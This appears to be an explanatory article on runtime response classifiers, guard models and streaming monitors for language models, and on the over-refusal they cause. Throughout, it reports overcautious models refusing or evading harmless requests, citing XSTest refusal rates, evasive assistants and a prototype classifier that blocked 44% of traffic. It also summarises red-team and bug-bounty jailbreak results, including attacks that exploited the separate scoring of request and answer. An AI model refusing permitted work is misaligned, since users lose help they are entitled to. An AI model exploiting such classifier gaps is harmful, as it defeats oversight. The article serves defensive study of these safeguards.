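# Runtime response classifiers and constrained decoding in language models, and the over-refusal they cause

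## Trained refusal, runtime filters and over-refusal

The ability that lets a chat assistant help with chemistry homework also lets it help with making a poison. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore train the underlying language model to decline harmful requests and add separate safeguards that work while the model is running. These safeguards include programs that score the request or the answer, rules that forbid certain words, and changes to the numbers inside the model. Both the training and the safeguards sometimes block harmless requests. For example, a programmer who asks how to kill a stuck process may get a lecture about violence.

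Evaluating a runtime safeguard requires measuring both how much harm it stops and how many harmless answers it blocks or spoils, because neither figure means much alone. A system that refused every request would stop all the harm but be useless.

### How a chat model writes an answer

The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network takes in the conversation and the answer so far, and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9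 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which softmax turns into probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08.

The system then samples, meaning it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds the token to the text and starts again. If it draws "all", the next set of probabilities depends on the text that now includes "all". It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end. Before applying softmax, the system divides every score by a setting called temperature. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the highest-scoring tokens. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to .59, and at 0.1 it rises to .95.

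A model writes its answer one token at a time, so nobody can check the full answer before the model begins. After each token, however, another program can read the text so far and, to prevent a harmful answer, change the probabilities for the next token or halt generation. Because the model chooses tokens with some randomness, it can refuse a request on one attempt and answer the same request on the next.

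### Refusal that comes from training

Developers train language models in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses. The last stage, preference alignment, uses pairs of candidate replies in which one has been marked as better, usually by people, and an algorithm makes the better reply more likely. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this stage with a user who asks how to embezzle money. The accepted reply declines because embezzling is a felony, while the rejected one starts explaining fake expense reports.

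This produces trained refusal, in which the model writes the refusal itself. It samples "I can't help with that" token by token, like any other text, because training has made those tokens probable after that sort of request.

According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI traditionally trained its models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it outright. The paper shows how this can go wrong with two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical figures about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge. The model fully answered the request worded like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Both requests were for the same information, so at least one response was a mistake.

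The problem is worst with dual-use knowledge or help, which serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Biology has many examples. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and anyone making a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen. Yuan and colleagues point out that if a model can only comply or refuse, the people who write its rules must either be overcautious ("never answer virology requests") or accept that the model will reveal some dangerous details.

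### Safeguards at run time, and their two errors

A runtime safeguard is separate from the model, so the developer can add, tune or remove it without retraining, and it still applies when safety training fails. In practice, developers combine safety training with runtime safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a safety-trained model surrounded by input filters, output filters and content monitors, and warns that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts.

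Every safeguard can fail in two ways. A false block, or false positive, is a harmless request or answer that the safeguard stops. Missed harm is a harmful request or answer that it lets through. Over-refusal is broader than false blocks and includes any refusal, blocking or evasion of harmless requests, whether caused by training or a runtime filter. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model past its safeguards, and a successful one is missed harm that someone caused deliberately.

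Over-refusal usually happens when a safe request resembles an unsafe one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which contains a violent verb and an animal's name but asks how to stop a computer program. The best-known test for over-refusal is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). It has 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to build a weapon in Minecraft, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe questions outright and another 21.6% in part. Without that prompt, it refused 14% outright. Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. The figures are for a 2023 model, but the test is still in use.

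A trained refusal and a filter's block can look much the same to the user, so a careful evaluation has to count them separately. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) sorts each prompt into one of four outcomes: blocked at the input, refused by the model, blocked at the output, or answered. Without a filter, the test recorded 3 refusals on the 250 safe XSTest questions. With an input filter it recorded 27, of which 24 were blocks by the filter. The same filter caught 181 of the 200 unsafe questions. The count of 3 without a filter was too high, because the keyword-based refusal detector had counted a good answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal.

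### One harmless question, four places to stop it

Besides training, a safeguard can act at four points: the request, the choice of each token, the model's internal activations, and the partial or finished answer. Suppose a student asks an assistant how a virus enters a cell, and the model's training would not make it refuse. The answer is in school textbooks. Proteins on the virus's surface attach to a receptor on the cell, and then either the cell swallows the virus or the viral and cell membranes fuse.

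An input classifier scores the question before the model writes anything, and if the score is above a set threshold, the model doesn't answer. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would catch many legitimate users. An update in August 2026 cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, and educational questions should now mostly pass. Virology remains on the list of dual-use subjects, however, so a more technical follow-up from the student could still be blocked. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an attached journal article could trigger the filter even if the student's own words would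 not.

At the second point, when the model chooses each token, a safeguard can forbid some tokens or make them less likely. If it removes "all" from the textbook's four words and rescales the rest, the probability of "the" rises from .33 to .59, "your" to .27 and "that" to .14. The model then continues with the remaining tokens. If "infect" were forbidden, the student would get an explanation of viral entry that avoids the word, perhaps clumsily or wrongly. This kind of failure is easy to overlook because there is no refusal to count.

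Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes on the way from the text to the scores. A safeguard can check them for signs of danger or change them, for instance along the refusal direction, a direction in activation space whose strength governs whether the model refuses. Either method can misfire if the student's question produces activations close to those of a question about making a virus more dangerous. When the safeguard changes the activations, the resulting refusal looks exactly like the model's own.

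The last check is on the answer. A response classifier scores what the model has written, either at the end or during generation. It has more evidence than an input classifier, because a textbook explanation is recognizable as one whatever the question was. But a good answer may mention how a change in a surface protein lets a virus infect a new species, and a classifier trained to flag that topic may fire at that sentence, so the student sees the text break off. Anthropic warns users that blocks can occur before any output or midstream.

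When a system uses several safeguards, their false blocks add up. If four checks each wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests, and their errors were independent, together they would block 3.9% (1 − 0.99⁴). In practice the errors probably overlap, because similar surface features trigger different checks, which would make the total lower.

### From toxic text to guard models

Runtime control of language models predates chat assistants. Around 2019, the main worry was that models trained on web text would produce insults and slurs. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) attached a small classifier to an existing model and used it to push the model's activations during generation towards text with a desired attribute. The classifier could be 100,000 times smaller than the model, which needed no further training.

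*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) compared this with cruder methods on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The model continued the openings of sentences from the web, and a commercial toxicity detector scored the continuations. After a harmless opening, plain GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries 48% of the time. Giving every word on a list of profanities and slurs zero probability lowered this only to 43%. Raising the probability of tokens that tend to occur in non-toxic text instead lowered it to 39%. The method of Dathathri and colleagues reached 17%, but it had only ten tries per opening, and so fewer chances to produce a toxic continuation, because each one took 14 seconds, against 0.2 for the plain model.

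Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook tested a design closer to today's products in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020). A classifier checked both the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and the bot changed the subject whenever the classifier flagged either one. On a test of deliberately provocative conversations, the unfiltered bot gave acceptable replies 55% of the time. A standard classifier raised this to 87.2%, and one also trained on people's attempts to provoke bots raised it to 94.4%. In ordinary chat, the standard classifier changed the subject 2.6% of the time and the second 0.3%, so the classifier that caught more harm also interrupted less. A filter that avoided whole topics such as politics, religion and medical advice interrupted 8% of the time, and people preferred talking to the bot without it.

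Detoxification harmed models' predictions more on some kinds of text than on others. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Pushing GPT-2's activations away from toxicity multiplied its perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words like "gay" or "Muslim". They traced the gap to the labelled comments used to train toxicity classifiers. Annotators often mislabel African-American English as toxic, and many toxic comments target minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and the identity words themselves as signs of toxicity, a mistake much like refusing to discuss a Python process but with worse consequences.

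With chat assistants, the problem also arose in training. Anthropic described an early case in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), where many versions of its assistant gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Answering "I can't answer that" was enough to score very well on hostile prompts, and it is easier to learn than being helpful. Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Constitutional AI* (2022) that the assistant could also get stuck after one objectionable request and stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They attributed this to the crowdworkers' ratings, which had rewarded evasion. They replaced the human judgements of harm with a short list of written principles, which a model used to criticise, revise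 and compare answers. They report that the new assistant was "virtually never evasive" and explained its objections instead, although with too much training it began to pad its replies to hostile prompts with reassurances that the user was valued and cared for.

Better training did not make the separate filter redundant. In 2023 Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot still had a safety classifier, which *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) calls a "second line of defense", and gave a canned reply when the classifier flagged the model's reply as unsafe. *YouthSafe* (2025) traces the development of filters from simple statistical classifiers, through online services such as OpenAI's moderation API, to guard models, which are language models used as classifiers. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) dates Llama Guard to 2023, WildGuard to 2024 and Qwen3Guard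 to 2025.

By 2026 a developer could choose to over-block. Anthropic defends the broad biology filter on Fable 5 by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months.

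## How a response classifier is built and trained

A response classifier is usually a language model, smaller than the one it guards, that a developer has retrained to estimate how likely an answer is to be harmful. The developer writes down which content to forbid and which to allow, produces example answers of both kinds, labels them, and trains the small model on them. A poor choice at any of these steps can make the classifier block harmless answers.

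### Two answers about arson

Suppose a chatbot gives two answers about arson. The first explains how investigators work out where a fire started and test the debris for traces of petrol. The second explains how to burn down a building without leaving those traces. Both mention ignition, accelerants and evidence, so a classifier that reacted only to alarming words would score them about the same.

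Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) also use arson as an example in *HaloGuard 2.0*, their report on an open guard model, and insist that the label must depend on the answer, not the question. Someone who asks for arson techniques may get a refusal or an explanation of how fires are investigated, and both are safe answers. An innocent question can get a harmful answer if the model volunteers too much. The report distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones on the same subject by how specific the practical detail is, whether a reader could act on it, and what the answer is meant to achieve. The classifier has to learn these differences from examples.

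### The written policy

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its classifiers, starting from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English. The published constitution is about chemical weapons. Its forbidden half covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising the chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's most tightly controlled group, as well as evading checks by suppliers and export authorities.

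The allowed half is much longer. It includes the chemistry of baking, soap and fireworks, school laboratory procedures, and even very basic or vague information about chemical weapons. Some entries resemble forbidden ones but are harmless, such as purifying natural gas or developing a release system for a computer program. The allowed half also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content.

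Adding training examples based on the allowed list improved the detection of attacks by more than 40%. Sharma and colleagues think this is because they set the threshold according to how many harmless requests the classifiers block. A classifier that recognises harmless requests reliably can run at a lower threshold without blocking more of them, so it catches more attacks. In early experiments, the researchers also reduced false blocks by checking which harmless subjects a previous version refused, adding those subjects to the list and training again.

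### Making and labelling the examples

Sharma and colleagues had a helpful-only model, which Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, write most of the examples. It wrote questions for the entries on both lists, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals, because these make the training data worse. The researchers then made more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones, varying the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and rewriting examples in the style of known jailbreaks. Each new version keeps the meaning of the original, so it can keep the same label. They also added ordinary harmless material from contractors, not from customers' conversations.

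Alibaba's Qwen team used a similar method for a much broader policy. Its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine categories, from violence to copyright violation, and a training set of more than 1.19 million examples, 59% of them answers and the rest prompts. Chat models rarely write unsafe answers, so the team got them from a base model, which has been through pretraining but not safety training. It then translated material into 15 more languages. For many unsafe prompts, the team also wrote a safe one with the same structure, such as "How to make a cake" to go with "How to make a bomb", so that the classifier would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of an unsafe prompt.

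That helps with the shared-word mistakes that XSTest measures, but not much with the arson example, where the two answers share a subject and most of their vocabulary. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, illustrates the method with recipes for mustard, which the policy allows, and mustard gas, which it doesn't. Unlike the arson answers, those can be told apart by topic alone.

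A synthetic example can take its label from the list entry used to prompt it. Other examples have to be labeled by a judge. The Qwen team had several of its own models vote on each example, and the combined labels had an F1 score above 0.9 against human labels on a small test set. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are truly harmful with the share of harmful items that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

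Some examples have no agreed label, so the Qwen3Guard team used disagreement between two models to label them. It had noticed that doubling the proportion of safe examples in the training data made a classifier pass borderline cases it had previously flagged. It therefore trained a strict model and a loose one on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, ran both on data that neither had seen, and labeled everything they disagreed about "controversial". A company using Qwen3Guard can decide whether to block controversial answers. How often a classifier blocks borderline answers therefore depends partly on the proportion of safe examples in its training data, which a developer may have chosen for some other reason.

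More training examples don't always improve a classifier. Anthropic trained its first prototype partly on attacks written by a language model, but left them out of a later version. The harmless examples among them were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the line between allowed and forbidden content less clear.

Human labels are not always reliable. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by one version of their guard, many of them on public test sets. Two-thirds were real mistakes by the model. The test's label was wrong in 19.4% of cases, and in 18.1% the test followed a different policy (a few errors had two causes).

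### Training the model and reading the score

Meta's Llama Guard is a simple example of the training step. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) took hostile prompts from a dataset Anthropic released, generated answers with one of Meta's own models, and had Meta's in-house testers label the 13,997 resulting prompts and responses. They used three-quarters of the data to fine-tune the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters. The training took 500 steps on one machine with eight GPUs.

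Llama Guard's input contains the policy, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's. It first outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If the text is unsafe, it then lists the codes of the categories that the text violates. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer falls under criminal planning.

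Because "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, the classifier can give a score instead of only a yes or no. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as its first token. If the logits are 2.0 for "safe" and 0.5 for "unsafe", and every other token is negligible, softmax gives probabilities of .82 and .18, so the answer's score is .18. The system would pass this answer at a threshold of .5 and block it at a threshold of .1.

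Inan and colleagues wanted users to be able to change the policy without retraining the model, so they had to stop the model from memorising a single policy. In some training examples, they deleted the category that the text violated from the list given to the model and changed the label to "safe". The model could then get the right answer only by using the list.

Sharma and colleagues read their input classifier's score in much the same way. They put the conversation into a template that describes the task and ends with "The dialog was", and the classifier predicts whether "harmful" or "not harmful" comes next. Their output classifier instead has an extra layer, called a value head, which turns the classifier's internal activations into a single number *z*. The score is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a *z* of 0 gives .5 and a *z* of 3 gives .95. In their comparison, predicting the next word was more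 accurate for both classifiers, but they chose a value head for the output classifier because it makes scoring an answer simpler while the model is still writing it.

The choice of starting model also affects over-refusal. Sharma and colleagues got the best results from a model that had only been pretrained. A model with safety training has already learned a standard of harm other than the policy's, and may, for instance, treat all talk of explosives as dangerous when the policy forbids only chemical weapons.

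### Anthropic's strict prototype and its successor

Sharma and colleagues built these classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as ways of prompting that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. They worry less about a single leaked answer, because a person without training would need correct help with many steps to make a weapon. The system pairs an input classifier with an output classifier that doesn't see the request.

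Anthropic built a prototype classifier from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used it to guard the same model. Anthropic then invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a success. About 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417, based on usage logs and their own reports. The usual description, "more than 3,000 hours", refers to the low end of that range.

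The participants submitted 113 reports. None of them answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. When the researchers required similar detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. One report initially seemed to succeed because a bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the text. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading rather than in the classifiers, so the researchers think the grades overstate how useful the answers were.

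However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate Sharma and colleagues call impractical. It was hard to break partly because it blocked so much. The human test was therefore evidence that two classifiers could withstand a large and motivated group of attackers, but not that a usable system could.

The researchers also compared the parts of the system on a sample of the participants' prompts. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. This rate was low because the participants had often changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer dangerous. Ordinary safety training lowered the rate only to 14%. An input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%, so the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the harmful answers that got past the input classifier.

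For the revised system, Anthropic lengthened the allowed list, used more training data and more kinds of rewording, and reset the thresholds. It also built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they were guarding. The policy for the main tests covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that, of 10,000 jailbreak prompts it generated, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

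Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The increase wasn't statistically significant, but the classifiers may still have caused extra refusals that the sample was too small to distinguish from chance. If the figure is right, it amounts to 3,800 more refusals per million conversations.

The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Nearly all of the increase came from the input classifier. In the traffic that Sharma and colleagues sampled, the average input was 19,323 tokens long, because it included the earlier conversation and any attached text, while the average answer was 607 tokens. Both classifiers were the same size, so by this estimate the output classifier accounted for only about 3% of the added compute.

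The classifiers also block chemists more often than the average over all traffic suggests. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, Claude refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The false-block rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam for language models, but 26% on the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA. Researchers would therefore probably notice the classifiers much more than undergraduates would. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes while catching as many attacks, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that the small ones aren't good enough at advanced chemistry. That seems plausible, though a larger classifier would also need more computation.

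No one repeated the original human test on the revised system, so the 86% and 4.4% come from automatic attacks on a narrower policy than the one the participants faced. The researchers also trained the improved classifiers on the prototype's broader policy, which gave a false-block rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic, compared with the prototype's 44%. In a public challenge in February 2025, four of 339 participants got answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons, one of them using what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

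### Open guard models and their scores

Anthropic doesn't publish its classifiers, but several developers release guard models that anyone can download. Since Llama Guard, the main changes have been larger training sets with more synthetic data, support for more languages, and guards that score an answer while the model is still writing it. Qwen3Guard has one version that classifies finished answers and another, called Stream, that classifies the answer at every token.

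OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy that the developer supplies at run time, reasons about it in writing, and then gives a verdict, so developers can change the rules by editing the policy instead of retraining the model. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier never sees the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. Reasoning through a policy this way is slow and takes a lot of computing. OpenAI uses a similar internal model called Safety Reasoner, and in some recent launches safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of all computing. In areas such as biology, smaller classifiers first select the material for Safety Reasoner to review.

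A model that reads the policy can still misapply it. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) includes a test in which the model had to judge each text under several policies at once and get every label right. The 120b model did this 46.3% of the time and the 20b model 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can do better than a model that reasons from the policy.

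HaloGuard 2.0, from 2026, is far smaller, at 0.8 billion parameters. Lenin and colleagues compared it with other open guards on six English test sets of answers, using F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. A guard has an F1 of 82 if 84% of the answers it flags are harmful and it flags 80% of all harmful answers. One test set consists of models' answers to the XSTest questions, and most of these are safe answers to questions that sound dangerous.

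| Guard model | Parameters (billions) | Average F1 on six test sets | F1 on answers to XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 70.5 | 89.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 68.9 | 88.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 | 80.9 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, finished answers | 4 | 83.6 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, finished answers | 8 | 83.6 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3Guard Stream | 4 | 81.0 | 88.5 |
| HaloGuard 2.0, first training phase only | 0.8 | 72.8 | 68.0 |
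| HaloGuard 2.0, as released | 0.8 | 83.6 | 85.4 |

Averaged over the six test sets, HaloGuard scores level with Qwen3Guard models five to ten times its size, but its scores may be inflated. Lenin and colleagues studied the guard's errors on these test sets and based new training examples on them. They removed exact and near copies of the test items, but a guard trained on the kinds of question it got wrong should still do better on these tests than on new ones. On the XSTest answers, the test most relevant to over-refusal, HaloGuard trails the others and wrongly flags 5.4% of the safe answers, about 20 of 368.

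Across all six test sets, HaloGuard wrongly flags 14.3% of safe answers and misses 19.5% of harmful ones. Many of the test questions cover sensitive subjects, so its false-block rate in ordinary conversation should be much lower. Even so, the best small open guards make many mistakes on the cases where a guard matters most. The multilingual version of HaloGuard wrongly flags 4.7% of safe answers in English but 12.8% in Hindi.

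A low score can also mean that the guard and the test follow different policies. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows this with two sets of test prompts, Aegis and ToxicChat. When the largest model counted controversial prompts as unsafe, it scored 91.4 on Aegis and 68.9 on ToxicChat. When it counted them as safe, it scored 76.0 and 82.8. Llama Guard's low averages may partly have the same cause. The Qwen team found less of this disagreement over answers than over prompts. It suggests that some test writers let borderline questions through because they expect a safe answer, while others want them stopped at the start.

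### A guard that doesn't read the answer

HaloGuard takes the user's question as input along with the answer, because "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmless or harmful depending on what the user asked for. But the classifier can learn to judge by the question alone. In the first batch of HaloGuard's training data, 97.8% of the 144,721 unsafe answers were harmful from their first token. HaloGuard is trained to give a verdict at every token, including the first, when there is almost nothing to read. The easiest way to get those early verdicts right is to predict them from the question, and the prediction remains correct at later tokens because a harmful answer stays harmful to the end. Lenin and colleagues say that most collections of training answers have this flaw, so a classifier can score well by judging the question without reading the answer.

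Researchers tested whether a guard was relying on the question instead of the answer, using 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same question, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. After the first phase of training, the guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe answer, as it occasionally would have if it were judging the answers and making mistakes. It was responding to the question, which both answers shared. When it did flag a harmful answer, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began.

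A response classifier that relies on the question causes false blocks because it gives a safe answer to an alarming question the same verdict as a harmful one. If a crime novelist asks how arsonists escape detection and the model begins a careful account of how investigators catch them, the classifier would block the reply after a word or two. Even a refusal can trigger it. In one version, 37.4% of false blocks came within the first three tokens of the answer. Such a classifier wastes the evidence in the answer and acts as a second input classifier, likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

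Lenin and colleagues tried to reduce false blocks by relabelling 19,033 borderline answers on sensitive subjects as safe and training the classifier on them. False blocks fell by half, but the share of harmful answers the classifier caught fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because it had begun to treat whole subjects as safe. They had more success when they paired every safe answer with an unsafe one to the same question, similar in length and vocabulary, so that the classifier could no longer reach the right verdict from the question alone. About half of the unsafe answers in this second batch began harmlessly.

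In an early attempt, different models wrote the safe and unsafe versions in each matched pair. The guard's score on the matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on the six public test sets rose by only 0.16. Lenin and colleagues think this was partly because the guard had learned to recognise the two models' writing styles. They then had the same model write both versions.

Training on the new examples alone made the guard worse on the public tests, so the released version averages the guard's parameters from before and after this training. False positives on the six test sets fell from 1,465 to 912, and the average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6. But averaging partly restored the old behaviour. In an earlier round of the same experiment, the retrained model caught 72.6% of the harmful turns in the matched pairs, and the averaged model caught 47.6%.

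The output classifier in Anthropic's 2025 system can't take the shortcut of judging the question instead of the answer, because it never sees the question. It also can't use the question when that would help, as with the ambiguous recipe. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) worked on exchange classifiers, which score the answer together with the conversation that led to it. These classifiers have the missing context, but they can also take the shortcut.

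## Judging an answer while it is being written

Chat assistants usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. If a response classifier scores only the finished answer, the user has already read the text by the time it is scored. The developer could hide the text until the check finishes, but at 50 tokens a second the user would then wait 12 seconds for a 600-token answer. A streaming classifier removes most of that wait by scoring the partial answer, or prefix, while the model writes the rest. It stops the model if the score passes a threshold.

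A classifier that judges an answer while it is being written has less evidence than one that reads the finished answer. An answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", an example from Lenin and colleagues, could turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a working recipe. Blocking at that point could cut off an overview, but waiting until the classifier is certain could let the user read part of a recipe.

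### Stopping too early and too late

Lenin and colleagues point out that streaming adds two kinds of error to false blocks and missed harm. The classifier can stop an answer that would have stayed safe, or it can stop a harmful answer only after the user has read the harmful part. Ordinary test scores don't reveal late stops because they count a flag on the last token the same as a flag on the first. Early stops are hard to count in live use because the model never writes the rest of the answer. To find out whether a block was a mistake, a developer has to let the model finish with the classifier switched off.

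A lower threshold produces fewer late stops and more early ones. Choosing between an input classifier and a streaming one involves a similar trade-off, which *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) sums up as "Monitoring trades rejection for exposure." Letting the model start answering a suspicious request can let a harmless answer through, but the user may also see the beginning of a harmful one.

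Guards also differ in how often they check. HaloGuard 2.0 scores every token, which takes 0.37 milliseconds per token on one high-end GPU checking 64 answers at once. This adds almost no delay, but many of its scores are for unfinished sentences. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks one sentence at a time. The model writes the next sentence while the guard scores the current one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. The user waits for roughly one sentence at the start.

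A guard that scores every token also needs a rule for turning many scores into one decision. If one score over a moderate threshold were enough, an isolated spike would end a harmless answer, and if the rule required a long run of high scores, it could never stop a harmful answer of two or three words. HaloGuard stops the answer when one token scores at least 0.975 or two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. Later harmless text can't reverse the decision.

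### Labels for half an answer

Training data usually has one label for each whole answer, but a streaming classifier has to score each prefix, meaning the text written so far. In Anthropic's 2025 system, Sharma and colleagues gave every prefix the label of the full answer, so the output classifier learned to predict whether the full answer would be harmful. A harmless opening that leads equally often to harmful and harmless answers should then score 0.5.

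They partly corrected this by gradually changing the classifier's prediction, over the first three-quarters of training, from the score at the current token to the highest score so far. They chose the highest score because a single high score ends the answer in live use. They didn't use it from the beginning because each answer would then have corrected the classifier through only one token, which can make training unstable.

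Other developers label the place where the harm starts. For Qwen3Guard Stream, according to Lenin and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen team sampled several continuations from each prefix of an unsafe answer and looked for the earliest prefix whose continuations were mostly unsafe. A language model then confirmed the position. HaloGuard's training data marks the first character of the harmful passage. Tokens before it count as safe and those after it as unsafe, and training gives extra weight to tokens near the boundary. If an answer opens with "I can't help with that" and then gives the procedure anyway, the refusal is safe and the harm begins with the procedure.

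A guard trained only on complete answers may do badly on partial ones. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested monitors that keep false alarms below a chosen rate. Monitors using a guard trained to label individual tokens caught nearly all the harmful answers in the FineHarm dataset. Monitors using Llama Guard, Meta's guard for whole messages, scored conversations turn by turn and caught less than 80% of the harmful ones in a different dataset. The two tests used different guards and different datasets, so the training may explain only part of the gap.

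### Scoring the answer together with the request

In further testing of the 2025 design, Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that worked because the system scored the request and the answer separately. They replaced both classifiers with one exchange classifier, which first scores the request alone. As the model writes, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation. The system stores the classifier's calculations for earlier text, so it only has to process the new tokens.

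The input classifier, which had been fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, was also run on the answer, so no new model had to be trained. An exchange classifier of this kind can still block an alarming request before the model has written anything, so it prevents the same harmless answers as an input classifier would.

Paid testers then tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Testers found 13 of these vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design, and 2 in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work as reported by the testers.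 Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities roughly halved, but the counts are small. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four vulnerabilities, and two or fewer would turn up by chance about one time in five. The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run, because it used a model the size of Haiku to read the answers, where the older design used a smaller one.

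### Reusing the model's own activations

A linear probe is much cheaper because it reuses numbers that the guarded model has already computed. If ψ_t is the list of the model's activations at token *t*, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

p_t = σ(W·ψ_t + b)

Here W is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the results and b to get a logit *z*. The function σ turns *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), as in the 2025 output classifier. Training adjusts only W and b, not the guarded model.

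Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open Gemma 3 models to estimate how much computation a probe saves. A probe that uses every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

A probe trained on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 stopped almost as many attacks as a language model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and more than a fine-tuned model about a third of that size. The test used about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose work was not in the training data. The probe worked best when it used all the layers, letting about 1.4% of the attacks through.

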